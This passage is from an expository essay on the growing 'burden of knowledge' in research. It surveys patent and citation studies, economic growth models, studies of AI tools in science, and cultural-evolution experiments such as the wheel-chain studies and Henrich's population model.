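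They also measured "disruption". A paper's score is positive when later papers tend to cite it without citing the earlier work it built on. In fields with 1,000 papers a year, 49% of papers had a positive score, compared with 13% in fields with 100,000.

Large fields also tend to be old, so age might explain some of this. Chu and Evans found that size had an effect beyond that of time, but accepted that they couldn't rule out other causes. Even veteran researchers cited the famous papers more in years when their field published more, which favours overload as the explanation because it suggests the habit doesn't come only from how newcomers are trained. Progress may also have moved into small specialities, which Chu and Evans's broad subject categories would hide.

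If they are right, K grows more slowly than the number of papers suggests, partly because individual readers can't keep up. The effect on R is less clear. A fixed list of famous papers may hinder new ideas, but it gives newcomers a reading list that doesn't grow with the field.

James Evans later helped cast doubt on the disruption measure. In *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science*, Fang and Evans (2025) classified a paper's role by what other researchers cite alongside it. The paper serves as a foundation when they cite it with later work that builds on it, and as an extension when they cite it with the older work it drew on. When they cite it with neither, they are usually borrowing a ready-made part, such as a method or a piece of software. Fang and Evans call this generalization. About 74% of the citations that count as disruptive were of this kind, so a falling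 disruption score need not mean that fewer papers are overturning their fields. This result does not affect the findings about concentrated citations.

The share of borrowing citations an average paper received fell from 0.405 in 1950 to 0.214 in 1990, as disciplines built up their own literatures, then rose to 0.382 by 2024. Fang and Evans checked their interpretation against the text of the citing papers. Researchers mentioned a borrowed work 1.31 times on average, compared with 1.82 times for an extension, and were more likely to use it than to compare or challenge it.

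Borrowing tools this way can hold R down while the literature grows, because the borrower doesn't have to learn the field the tool came from. A biologist can run a statistical package after reading one paper about it and none of the hundreds behind it. The biologist then needs to learn less to produce the next result, but still doesn't understand the statistics.

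## What the growing stock of knowledge costs each new researcher

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2008) used patent records to study how much people learn before they add something new. He started from the observation that knowledge, unlike other kinds of wealth such as a factory, can't be signed over to someone else. Everyone is born knowing almost nothing and learns at a limited rate. Newton wrote that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants, and Jones added that a newcomer must first climb up their backs, which gets harder as knowledge accumulates.

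Jones uses the term *burden of knowledge* for the growing amount a newcomer must learn before reaching the *research frontier*, the point in a field beyond which results are new. Newcomers can train longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or learn a smaller part of the field and rely on other people for the rest. Jones's example is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn the design into a working chip. According to a history Jones quotes, Federico Faggin, who joined them, was probably the only person in the world who did.

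### Evidence from patents

Jones used 2.9 million patents the United States granted between 1963 and 1999. For the 2.1 million granted from 1975 onwards, the records also list the inventors' names and citations to earlier patents. Patents don't give ages, so Jones wrote a program that looked up names and postcodes on a public website of birthdays. It found a unique match for 56,281 inventors.

To estimate how much knowledge lies behind a patent, he counted the patents it cites, the patents those cite, and so on back through the records. He called a patent "deep" if this count was high. He reported six findings, three about change over time and three about depth.

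| | Over time | Where knowledge is deeper |
|---|---|---|
| Inventors per patent | Up from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 by the end of the period | More |
| Switching between fields | Down by about 6% per decade | Less |
| Age at first invention | Up by 0.66 years per decade | Almost the same |

Team size rose in all 36 technology categories Jones examined. Among deep patents, those one standard deviation deeper had about one more inventor. Large teams tended to cite fewer patents, so their inventions probably don't look deeper just because they cite more.

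The figures on switching fields cover only solo inventors, because a specialist who joins a team can appear on patents in many fields they know little about. Solo inventors became less likely to change fields between one patent and the next in 34 of the 36 categories.

The age figures are the least reliable. Jones had postcodes only for inventors who had not yet signed over a patent to an employer, so his sample, about 7.5% of American inventors, includes unusually many people who had at some point worked independently. He also had to exclude anyone whose first recorded patent came before age 25 or after 35, because an older person's "first" patent might only be the first since the records began.

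Taken at face value, a rise of 0.66 years per decade would increase the age at first invention by less than seven years over a century. In that time, the scientific literature would grow more than fiftyfold at the long-run rate that Bornmann and colleagues estimated. So if age at first invention is a fair guide to R, the amount one person must know to make an advance, R has grown far more slowly than the literature.

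Inventors could be starting later even if the frontier of knowledge hasn't moved away. Jones (2005), in a working paper of the same title, pointed out that people will train for longer as the economy grows because a good invention earns more in a larger market. But if longer training were the only change, inventors should have become broader. Jones's best evidence is that they became narrower despite studying for longer, which is hard to explain unless there was more to learn.

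### Why inventors in deep fields don't start later

The age at which people made their first invention varied surprisingly little with the depth of knowledge in their field. Drug patents had 2.91 inventors on average and amusement device patents had 1.41, which fits the idea that there is more to know about drugs. Yet in 31 of the 36 categories, the average age at first invention was about 29, whether people worked on furniture, organic compounds or nuclear technology. The sample included only people aged 25 to 35, which narrows the differences between these averages, but Jones found much the same with other age ranges.

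To explain this, he modeled the knowledge behind each field as a circle. An inventor learns an arc of the circle. The arc's breadth, b, is the fraction of the circle it covers, and the field's depth, D, is the total amount to learn around the circle, so the inventor learns b × D. A team has to cover the whole circle to complete an invention, so it needs at least 1/b people, rounded up.

Suppose inventors in every field learn 10 units of knowledge. If toy design requires 20 units in total, each designer covers half the field and needs one partner. If drug research requires 40, each researcher covers a quarter and needs three partners. The drug team is twice as large, even though its members have studied no longer than the toy designers.

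Drug researchers could learn 20 units and work in pairs, but in Jones's model people's career choices rule this out. If drug research took more learning and paid no better, fewer people would go into it. Those who did would duplicate each other's work less, so each would have more new ideas and earn more. People keep choosing between fields in this way until lifetime incomes are equal everywhere. Inventors in the model also do best by spending a fixed proportion of their lifetime income on education. Since their incomes are equal, they all get the same amount of education, and those in a deeper field specialize more narrowly instead of training for longer.

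The fixed proportion comes from the equations Jones chose, in which a given percentage increase in breadth always raises an inventor's output by the same percentage, and the time spent learning behaves similarly. With other equations, the ages might be only roughly equal. But the model shows how R can stay level while a field gets deeper. Inventors choose how much to learn and leave the rest to their colleagues, rather than having to know a fixed amount before they can contribute.

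### The cost to economic growth

Narrowing has a price, because Jones assumes that people who know less of their field have fewer ideas. When the economy grows at a steady rate, that rate is

g = g_L × (1 − σ) / (1 − χ + β(δ − 1/ε))

where

- g is the yearly growth rate of productivity;
- g_L is the growth rate of the population, and of the number of inventors;
- σ, between 0 and 1, measures how much inventors in the same specialty duplicate each other's work;
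- χ measures how existing technology affects the supply of new ideas, and is positive if old ideas help people to find new ones and negative if the easy ones have gone;
- β measures how much an inventor's output depends on breadth, so that doubling b multiplies the rate of new ideas by 2 to the power β;
- δ measures how fast fields deepen, so that when productivity doubles, D grows by a factor of 2 to the power δ;
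- ε measures how steeply the cost of education rises, so that learning twice as much costs 2 to the power ε times as much.

The burden of knowledge is the term β(δ − 1/ε). As productivity rises, so do incomes and spending on education, and 1/ε measures how much extra learning that spending buys. If δ exceeds 1/ε, fields deepen faster than people can afford to learn, and each generation covers a smaller part of the circle. If the two are equal, breadth stays constant and the burden is zero.

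As an invented example, suppose the population grows by 2% a year, with σ = 0.5, χ = 0, β = 0.5 and ε = 1. If δ is 1, the burden term is zero and productivity grows by 1% a year. Raising δ to 3 increases the burden term to 1, which doubles the denominator and cuts growth to 0.5%.

With a constant population, g_L and steady growth are both zero. Productivity could still rise, because an inventor in the model can always reach some part of the frontier by learning a narrower arc, but it would rise by smaller and smaller percentages. Jones concluded that society may need ever more researchers to keep growth going. He also described possible ways to avoid this, including richer technological opportunities, better teaching, and a scientific revolution that leaves people with less to learn.

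### Tests in mathematics and economics

Teams may also have grown for other reasons. Email and cheap flights make it easier to work together, and researchers have to share expensive equipment. They now list as co-authors people they would once have thanked in a footnote. Academics under pressure to publish may spread their risk over several joint projects.

Mathematics is a useful test because it needs so little equipment. In *The Burden of Knowledge in Mathematics*, Brendel and Schweitzer (2019) followed 48,851 people who published in ten leading journals over 64 years. The age at which people first published in one of these journals rose, and so did the number of co-authors. Single-author articles also cited more earlier work, which can't be due to extra authors adding their own references. Better search tools could explain the longer reference lists, however, and fiercer competition for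 space in leading journals could explain some of the rise in age.

The same pair found a similar pattern in 45 years of economics papers. *A burden of knowledge creation in academic research* (Schweitzer and Brendel, 2021) reports that first-time authors became older, reference lists in debut articles grew longer, co-authorship increased and researchers switched fields less often. Some of these trends continued into the 2020s in three leading economics journals. *The Demographic and Research Styles of Economics Writing* (2025) reports that the average age of their authors has risen almost steadily since the 1960s, and that the number of authors per paper has grown most sharply in the latest decade. Economists also increasingly produce their own data instead of using existing figures, which requires more people even if it doesn't require more knowledge.

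These studies all track trends that rose together, so they can't show what caused what. Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2013), in *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, found a case in which the frontier moved suddenly. Soviet mathematicians were world leaders in some subjects, such as operator theory and partial differential equations, but their government restricted travel and foreign publication and kept much of the work secret. When that work became available to everyone else around 1990, mathematicians elsewhere had much more to learn in the subjects where the Soviets had been strong, but only a little more in subjects such as abstract harmonic analysis.

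Agrawal and his co-authors compared papers from the twenty years before the Soviet collapse with papers from the twenty years after, leaving out any with a Soviet author. The average number of authors rose from 1.34 to 1.78 in subjects where the Soviets were strong, and from 1.26 to 1.55 elsewhere. In a more careful comparison, the extra increase was 8%, and it did not begin until shortly after 1990. The spread of email can't easily explain this, because email would have had to help researchers more in the subjects where the Soviets were strong, such as operator theory.

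Many Soviet mathematicians emigrated after 1990, and competition with them for jobs might also have driven people to collaborate. But the same pattern appeared in Japanese journals, although few of the emigrants went to Japan. Mathematicians in the affected subjects also cited more Soviet work and became more specialised, as Jones's theory predicts. The published version, *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (2016), reports the effect in countries outside the United States.

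The Soviet case is the best evidence that new knowledge causes larger teams, but it suggests the effect may be modest, because teams grew by 23% even in subjects with little Soviet work to absorb. Email, travel, changing habits of giving credit and the ordinary growth of mathematics may each account for some of that increase, but the Soviet case doesn't show how much each contributed.

The reason research teams are growing affects how grant applications should be reviewed. If teams grow because no single person knows enough, a single reviewer may not know enough to judge an application either, and Jones has proposed using teams of reviewers. If they grow because laboratories have to share expensive machines, one reviewer is enough, since judging a proposal doesn't require using the machine.

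### Falling research productivity

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, defined research productivity as growth divided by the number of researchers. If the number of researchers doubles while an industry keeps improving by 2% a year, research productivity halves.

Research productivity has fallen nearly everywhere Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured it. Chip makers had kept up Moore's law, but doubling the density of a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In their 2017 working paper, they put the yearly fall at 6.8% for computer chips and about 5% for crop yields. Productivity declined similarly in medical research on cancer and heart disease. It also fell in more than 85% of the individual companies sampled, though the data there are poorer.

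"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimated how many researchers the whole American economy's research spending could have paid for by dividing that spending by the wages of highly educated workers. That number had grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. Most of the fall came from adding researchers without getting faster growth. The slowdown in growth accounts for less than a factor of two.

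These figures depend on measuring progress in percentages. Suppose a fixed group of researchers raises an industry's productivity by 2 points every year. Starting from 100, that is 2% growth. When productivity reaches 200, the same 2 points are 1% growth, so measured research productivity has halved even though the group still adds 2 points a year. Bloom and his co-authors themselves said that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" The OECD considers this choice of measure central to the dispute over their work.

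Even if the measure is right, it doesn't show that the burden of knowledge is to blame. Researchers may already have made the easiest discoveries, which would make χ negative in the equation above. With the invented numbers, setting χ to −1 and the burden term to zero gives 0.5% growth, the same as the heavier burden did. We can't distinguish the two explanations using national growth figures. For computer chips, Bloom and colleagues also suggested that research productivity may have fallen so fast because companies expanded their research so fast.

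### Ailing institutions and ready-made tools

The way universities and funders operate could instead explain why scientists are getting older and their teams larger. Grant committees may favour people who already have a record, so newcomers wait longer to lead their own work. Cautious funders may prefer safe, labour-intensive projects that need large teams. Both trends could then occur even if there were no more to learn than before. If so, reform could reverse them, whereas a burden that comes from knowledge itself would return however well universities were run.

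Poor institutions could explain part of what happens in academic journals, but they explain Jones's patents less convincingly. Companies own about 80% of those patents, and Jones found larger teams under every type of owner. A bad grant system also would not make teams grow faster in operator theory than in harmonic analysis just when the Soviet work arrived.

A stronger objection is that researchers can use tools they couldn't build, such as electron microscopes. Jones's model assumes that a team's members must together understand every part of the circle. If equipment can replace some of that knowledge, they need to learn only the rest, and D can grow quickly without making their work harder.

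The inventors in Jones's data became more specialised even though they had access to the tools of their time. But his figures end in 1993. Fang and Evans found that the share of papers' citations that were "borrowing", mostly from ready-made methods and software, reached a low around 1990 and has nearly recovered since. Their figures cover papers, not patents, but they suggest that Jones may have studied a period when borrowing helped less than it does now. Even so, borrowing has not stopped teams from growing in economics.

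### Whether AI lightens the burden

Artificial intelligence could be a tool of this kind. Brendel (2018), in *Die Last des Wissens* ("The Burden of Knowledge"), cites Kurzweil's forecast that progress will accelerate until AI produces most new knowledge. If that happened, limits on how fast people learn would matter much less. But most of the evidence so far is about scientists who use AI to help with their own research.

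*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026) is the largest study, covering 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Hao, Xu and colleagues trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI, and it identified about 311,000. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers and received 4.84 times more citations than those who didn't. They also led their first project after 7.33 years on average, compared with 8.70 years for the others.

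Their teams were also smaller, with an average of 5.57 people instead of 6.90. They had 31% fewer junior scientists (1.99 instead of 2.89), but only 11% fewer scientists who had already led a project. Earlier independence and smaller teams are the opposite of what a growing burden of knowledge should produce, but they may not mean that AI is lightening that burden. The figures fit better with AI taking over routine work that beginners used to do than with AI replacing specialised knowledge, which should let teams do without more of their experienced specialists.

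The study can't show how much of this was caused by AI. Hao and colleagues found the advantage in papers and citations even among scientists with similar early careers, but people who take up new methods may differ in other ways. The study also defines AI broadly, including statistical techniques such as principal component analysis that are much older than today's chatbots. The results for recent language models are in the same direction but cover only a few years.

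Science as a whole seemed to narrow as individual scientists gained. Hao and colleagues used software to map papers so that those on similar topics lay close together. They then measured the distance from the centre of each batch of papers to its most distant paper. For papers that used AI, this distance was 4.63% shorter, and the papers were also more bunched together. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to engage with one another. The most likely reason for the narrowing is that AI works best where there is plenty of data, which draws people to the same topics.

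This narrowing differs from the one Jones found, because he measured how much of a field one person covers, while Hao and colleagues measured the range of subjects in a collection of papers. A scientist with AI tools could work on more subjects than before even if scientists as a group concentrated on fewer. The study therefore doesn't show whether AI makes individual researchers broader.

This crowding doesn't happen with every tool. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) examines AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Biologists used to need long, expensive experiments to find these shapes, but in July 2021 they gained access to hundreds of thousands of predictions. Basic research on proteins with previously unknown structures then rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins whose structures were already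 known. In this case AI drew researchers towards neglected subjects, perhaps because it supplied the missing data.

Such gains may be uneven across fields. *AI in Science*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, treats AI as a way to search huge numbers of possible combinations, which helps more in data-rich fields such as biology than in parts of physics where surprising observations are rare. It also treats human judgement as indispensable for forming explanations when data are scarce, so someone still has to learn enough to exercise that judgement.

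In *AI won't fix a broken system*, the neuroscientist and journalist Tim Requarth doubts that faster tools address the real problem. He borrows a comparison with adding lanes to a motorway when a tollbooth is causing the queue. Evidence on AlphaFold gives his view some support. Hill and Stein found no sign yet that early drug development had turned to the proteins whose structures AlphaFold had newly predicted. Laboratories also kept determining protein structures by experiment at almost the same rate as before, often with help from the predictions, so they still needed people who could do the experiments.

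## Whether technology improves without anyone understanding it

In Jones's model of the burden of knowledge, the members of a team must together understand everything their invention requires. But doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. If people can also improve things they don't understand, collective knowledge (K) can grow while individual understanding (U) stands still. A limit on what people can understand would then not be enough to stop technology from improving.

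Researchers have studied this question mostly with simple tools, as part of a wider argument about why humans have spread across the planet and other apes have not. Humans have *cumulative culture*: over generations, their skills and tools improve beyond what one person could invent alone. Researchers disagree about how much of that improvement requires *causal understanding*, which is knowing why a tool or practice works. People show this understanding when they correctly predict what a change to the tool or practice will do.

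### Reasoning and copying

In a 2010 paper, the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that humans live in a *cognitive niche*, meaning that they gain an advantage over plants and animals by reasoning about how things behave, and use language and cooperation to pool what they learn. ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) explains that, on this hypothesis, people typically invent and refine a tool within a single lifetime and adapt quickly when their environment changes.

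Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich, who study cultural evolution, defend the *cultural niche hypothesis*. Under this hypothesis, people make the same tool in slightly different ways, through tinkering or by mistake. Learners copy whoever seems to be doing well, so better versions spread and worse ones disappear. After enough generations, the tool is better than anyone could have designed, and nobody needs to have understood why. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* gives paper clips and dinner forks as examples. Both went through a series of inferior versions before one design prevailed.

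Henrich's best-known case is bitter manioc, a root that releases cyanide. In *The Secret of Our Success*, he describes how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots, separate the fibre and starch from the liquid, and leave the solids for two days before baking them. Boiling alone would remove the bitterness and prevent immediate illness. But cyanide in amounts too small to taste does serious harm over years. A sensible cook who tried leaving out steps would conclude that most of the work was pointless and would slowly poison her family, so she does better to copy her mother.

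The manioc example shows that people can preserve a practice they can't explain, but it doesn't show how they arrived at the practice. Because the harm is delayed, neighbours deciding whom to copy would miss the danger, just as a thoughtful cook would. People could have arrived at the method by copying only if families who processed the root thoroughly were noticeably healthier or left more descendants, and that would have taken a long time.

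O'Madagain and Tomasello (2021), in *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*, object that copying works only while the situation stays the same. If the usual materials run out, someone has to know why the technique worked in order to adapt it. They borrow Plato's example of a traveller to the city of Larissa, who is better off knowing why a road is the right one as well as which road to take. The rest of Henrich's own story supports them. Portuguese traders took manioc to West Africa in the seventeenth century without the Amazonian methods for preparing it, and chronic cyanide poisoning is still a problem in parts of Africa. Farmers who knew what the washing was for could have worked out a substitute.

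### The wheel experiments

In an experiment published in 2019, Boyd and three colleagues, led by Maxime Derex, tested the cultural niche hypothesis in Lille. Students tried to make a wheel roll faster down a one-metre sloping track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could go in any of 12 positions, giving 12⁴ = 20,736 arrangements.

The wheel's speed depends on its moment of inertia and its centre of mass. Placing the weights near the hub lowers the moment of inertia, so the wheel takes less force to set spinning. The wheel also gets a better start if its centre of mass is above the hub and towards the downhill side. These two aims conflict, because moving the centre of mass means moving some weight away from the hub.

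Each student had five attempts and then passed the last two arrangements, with their speeds, to the next student in a chain of five. Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* reports that across 14 chains the average speed rose from 123.6 metres per hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth, which cut the descent from about 29 seconds to 25. The maximum was about 154 metres per hour, so over 70% of the possible improvement came within four handovers.

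Afterwards each student saw ten pairs of wheels and predicted which of each pair would be faster. The average score was 4.60 out of 10 in the first generation and 4.47 in the fifth. Each question had three possible answers, so guessing would have scored about 3.3. Derex therefore exaggerated slightly when he told Scientific American that "they had no clue about why it works." The students understood a little, and their understanding stayed about the same while the wheels improved.

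In another 14 chains, students could also write a short theory for their successor. Speeds rose at about the same rate, and understanding again barely changed. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, 15 received one about inertia only, 17 one about the centre of mass only, 18 something irrelevant, and only 6 a theory that covered both. Students who inherited the inertia theory mostly built compact, balanced wheels and hardly varied the centre of mass. They did better than others on the test questions about inertia and worse on those about the centre of mass.

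The cognitive scientist Olivier Morin admired the experiment but didn't think it refuted the cognitive niche hypothesis. He pointed out that the students avoided arrangements that would obviously have made the wheel slower, rather than tinkering at random. They had already used a rough sense of how wheels behave to rule out many of the possible arrangements. Derex and his colleagues accept that reasoning plays some part.

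### Replies from Lyon and Gothenburg

*Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, on Springer Nature Communities, explains why François Osiurak and colleagues in Lyon suspected that the test was flawed. One of the three answers to each question was "no difference", and it was always wrong. Students who expected each answer to be right about equally often might have chosen it a third of the time. The Lyon team built their own wheel, wrote longer tests without that option and added a control group who never used the wheel. This time, understanding rose along with the wheel's speed. *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* reports the same result from a follow-up experiment in which participants received only partial or degraded information from their predecessors.

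A misleading option would have lowered scores in every generation, so it can't by itself make rising scores look flat. But it could have added enough noise to hide a small rise.

Högberg, Lombard and colleagues ran a third version in Gothenburg with 90 people (*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, 2024). They also removed the "no difference" option, and test scores rose only slightly. They measured understanding in a second way, by marking participants' written theories from 0 to 4. The theories improved over the first four generations, and people with better theories tended to have faster wheels. Scores on the test of wheel pairs were unrelated to theory quality or wheel speed.

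The Gothenburg team concluded that the original test was flawed because participants practised building wheels but were tested on comparing pictures of them. Marking participants' theories is also an imperfect test, because each participant had read the previous person's theory and may have copied a good explanation without understanding it.

Högberg and colleagues also doubt that the task can reveal much about how human thinking evolved, because it records only what people do. Participants chose the positions on a computer, and some were surprised to find a real wheel in front of them. By contrast, a hunter who makes bows has handled wood and string since childhood and depends on the bows for food.

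Osiurak also worked on a brain-imaging study by Bluet, Reynaud and colleagues (2025), *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others make or teach*, in which people were scanned while they watched videos of toolmaking. Areas that the team associates with reasoning about physical objects became more active when participants watched someone make a tool or teach how to make it. The same areas didn't respond when participants saw only the tool at several stages and had to infer how someone had made it, although reasoning ought to matter most in that case. The team suspects that the videos were too short. Activity in these areas also doesn't show that a person's reasoning was correct.

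### A version with nothing to understand

All three wheel experiments tested whether understanding rose along with speed, which can't show how much understanding contributed to the speed. In *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution of technology*, Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex instead varied whether there was anything to understand. Their two experiments had 900 participants in chains of five.

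Some participants adjusted a digital wheel. Others adjusted four sliders with the same payoffs as the matching wheel settings, but didn't know the task involved a wheel. For a third group, the researchers shuffled the payoffs at random among the 20,736 settings, so finding a good setting didn't help participants find a better one.

Payoffs rose across generations in all three groups, including the one with shuffled payoffs. People in that group could only try things and keep what worked, so improvement does not require causal understanding.

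It still helped a good deal. In the second experiment, copying with shuffled payoffs added about 1 penny per generation, or 4 pence over the whole chain. Participants whose sliders followed a pattern earned 3.86 pence more per attempt than those whose sliders didn't. Having something to reason about was therefore worth about as much as four generations of copying. (The advantage in the first experiment was larger, at 10.95 pence, but some of it was luck. People like to start with symmetrical settings, and these happened to pay well.)

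Most of the benefit in the second experiment came in the first three generations. After that, the best settings lay close to ones where the wheel wouldn't roll at all, and the participants' rough ideas weren't precise enough to tell the two apart. Knowing that the task involved a wheel brought no extra benefit, which counts against Osiurak's view that people rely on a special kind of reasoning about physical objects.

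### Bow makers in Tanzania

The Hadza of northern Tanzania provide a test outside the laboratory. More than 95% of Hadza men own a bow, and boys start making their own at about three. Designing a bow involves many trade-offs. For example, a change that makes the arrow faster may also make the bow louder and scare off the animal.

Jacob Harris and Brian Wood, working with Boyd, interviewed 64 skilled bow makers aged 15 to 77. According to ASU News, they asked questions such as whether an arrow would fly faster, slower or the same if the string sat further from the bow. The bow makers understood some of the trade-offs but not others, and some of their design choices seemed to follow custom instead of performance. Older men didn't understand more than younger ones, and no group of experts stood out. Harris and Wood therefore found no sign of distributed understanding, in which a man who couldn't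 explain part of his bow could ask somebody who knew.

However, these men were reproducing a good design, and the people who first developed it may have understood more. The Hadza evidence is therefore stronger on whether a technology can survive without full understanding than on how it became good. Harris thinks the two hypotheses are compatible, because some features of the bow seemed to depend on causal knowledge.

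People can more easily work out how to make simpler objects. In *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, Zwirner and Thornton (2015) had people make baskets, and argued that even beginners could plan a workable one by thinking about causes and effects. They suggest that early humans could have worked out how to make many of their tools by examining discarded ones. This becomes less plausible as tools grow more complicated.

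### What people pass on

An inherited theory may help or mislead. In *Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners' exploration*, Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues gave 160 people one of four theories about the Lille wheel and gave another 40 none. After five attempts, 45% of those who had received the correct theory, which combines inertia and the centre of mass, could state it, while nobody in the group without a theory had worked it out. A false theory also lasted. After watching their own wheels roll, 30% of those who had received it still put it forward, while nobody in the group without a theory did.

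People with a theory tried as many different arrangements as people without one, nearly five each. But most of the arrangements they tried fitted the theory, so they rarely saw evidence against it. Derex and colleagues compare this with early jet engines, whose turbine blades were attached in a way that let too much heat into the disc that held them. Engineers used expensive heat-resistant steel for almost ten years before they solved the problem by moving the attachment point further from the blade.

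People can avoid some of this by passing on less detail. *Socially guided individual learning mitigates the double-edged sword of pedagogy* found that learners given a rule of thumb later produced more varied solutions than learners given a finished solution.

What people pass on also depends on how fast the world changes. Roberts-Gaal, Bolic and Cushman (2025), in *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning*, had 1,093 people play a fishing game over six generations. Players chose a bait, and each bait caught one kind of fish 90% of the time. Then they left advice for the next generation. The researchers made successful players' advice more likely to survive, but didn't tell players this or show them how well they were really doing. In half the groups, the baits swapped which fish they caught with every generation.

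When the baits stayed the same, 95.5% of the final messages mentioned a bait and only 23.6% mentioned a fish, so people mostly passed on what to do without saying why. When the baits kept changing, 78.7% of the final messages mentioned which fish was worth catching, and players also explained more often how to catch it. O'Madagain and Tomasello would expect this, but only the groups whose baits stayed the same improved over the generations, perhaps because the other groups' explanations were often out of date by the time anyone read them.

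### When copying stops working

The cultural niche hypothesis requires learners to have something better to copy. Saral, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions and hinders cumulative cultural evolution*, found that an attractive wrong idea can leave them without it. Their 480 participants fed nine virtual plants, using 2 points for each blue nutrient, 6 for each yellow and 10 for each red. The harvest depended only on chance and on how many plants received a nutrient, not on colour, so the best solution was to give each plant one blue nutrient, for a total of 18 points.

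Half of the participants saw grey plants. Their scores rose by about 17 points with each generation as they discovered that blue nutrients were enough. The other half saw coloured plants, and many gave red nutrients to red plants and a mixture of red and blue to purple ones, which cost about five times as much as the best solution. This group's scores did not improve significantly over four generations.

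They were just as willing to copy successful people. When they chose whose advice to follow, they picked the highest scorer of three people 78% of the time, compared with 72% in the grey version. But they had fewer different solutions to choose from, because so many people had matched the colours. Only 52.4% of the solutions they tried were unique, compared with 77.8% in the grey version.

The mistake was also hard to notice in the game, because matching colours wasted around 70 points, while luck alone typically changed the score of someone who fed all nine plants by about 100. People with grey plants faced the same luck and still improved, so luck can't be the whole explanation. In real life, the evidence is often even less clear. Saral and colleagues mention bloodletting and the old belief that a herb shaped like a part of the body will cure that part. Practices like these lasted for centuries,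 so a society's stock of techniques can grow without its knowledge growing as much.

### Henrich's model of population size

If improvement comes partly from lucky variations, a larger population should produce more of them. Henrich turned this idea into a mathematical model in 2004. Everyone in a population of N people tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better by accident. The model has two parameters:

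- α is how far a typical copy falls short, and is larger for skills that are hard to learn;
- β is how much copies vary, so a high β means more lucky mistakes.

Henrich assumed that skill follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. With this curve, the best of N people is on average β ln N better than the mean. Learners gain that much by choosing the best person to copy. They then lose α − 0.577β on average, because the typical loss of α is partly offset by the few copies that turn out very well. (The number 0.577 is Euler's constant, which comes from the shape of the curve.) Subtracting the loss from the gain gives

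change in mean skill per generation = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill holds steady when this equals zero, which happens when ln N = α/β − 0.577. With α = 7 and β = 1, N is about 616. A population of 100 would then lose 1.8 units of skill per generation, and a population of 4,000 would gain 1.9.

| Difficulty of the skill (α/β) | People needed to maintain it |
|---|---|
| 5 | 83 |
| 6 | 227 |
| 7 | 616 |
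| 8 | 1,674 |
| 9 | 4,550 |
| 10 | 12,367 |

Each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the population needed for skill to rise by about 2.7. Skill can rise for as long as there are enough people, even though nobody in the model understands anything. If a skill becomes harder to copy as it improves, a population of fixed size eventually reaches a point where it can only just maintain what it has. Improvement stops there because there are too few people and too many copying errors, not because of a limit on what one mind can hold. The model leaves out the time it takes to learn, which Alex Mesoudi later added.

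### Tasmania

Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, perhaps 4,000 people lived there. They had only a couple of dozen kinds of tools, far fewer than people on the mainland, and ate no scaly fish. Earlier islanders had made bone tools and eaten fish, but bone tools and fish bones disappear from the archaeological record by about 3,500 years ago. Henrich suggested that once the islanders lost contact with the mainland, they were too few to keep up their most difficult skills. In the equation, a population of 4,000 would gradually lose any skill with α/β above about 8.9.

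Nobody has measured α or β for making a bone tool, so the model can fit almost any loss by assuming the skill was hard enough. The archaeologist Harry Allen had offered another explanation in 1979, arguing that Tasmanians gave up fish as the climate cooled because fattier foods, such as seals, were a better use of their time. If so, they made a sensible choice, and the skill disappeared because they no longer needed it.

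In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued that Henrich's model and a related one link population size to culture only under implausible conditions. One is that everyone can identify and copy the most skilled person in the whole population. In hunter-gatherer societies, children often learn from their parents. If they learned only from their parents, the gain from choosing the most skilled person, β ln N, would drop out of the equation and population size would make no difference.

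Vaesen and colleagues also argued that the predictions conflict with archaeological and ethnographic evidence. Studies of living and recent societies have had mixed results. Michelle Kline and Boyd compared fishing tools in ten Pacific island societies and found that larger populations had more kinds of tools. Mark Collard and colleagues found that, among hunter-gatherers, environmental risk predicted the variety of tools but population size did not.

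One reply is that the relevant number is how many people exchange ideas, not how many a census counts. *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (Derex and Boyd, 2015) supports this with an experiment in which people built virtual objects on a computer, together with software "bots" that learned from others. Groups produced more complex objects than isolated individuals did in the same time, and they did best when the population was large and only partly connected. If everyone can see everyone else's work, they may all settle on the same design too early. Reasoning still mattered for producing innovations, so group size was not a substitute for it.

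### Whether shared knowledge changes the mind

The argument that the gap leads to a wall assumes that one mind's capacity, C, is roughly fixed, but the knowledge around people might raise or lower it.

Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues proposed in 2021 that shared knowledge had made human brains smaller. They analysed 985 fossil and modern skulls and estimated that brain size began to fall about 3,000 years ago. They argued that because brains use a lot of energy, natural selection might have favoured smaller ones once people could rely on knowledge that others held or had written down. They compared humans with ants, whose colonies solve problems collectively and divide up the work.

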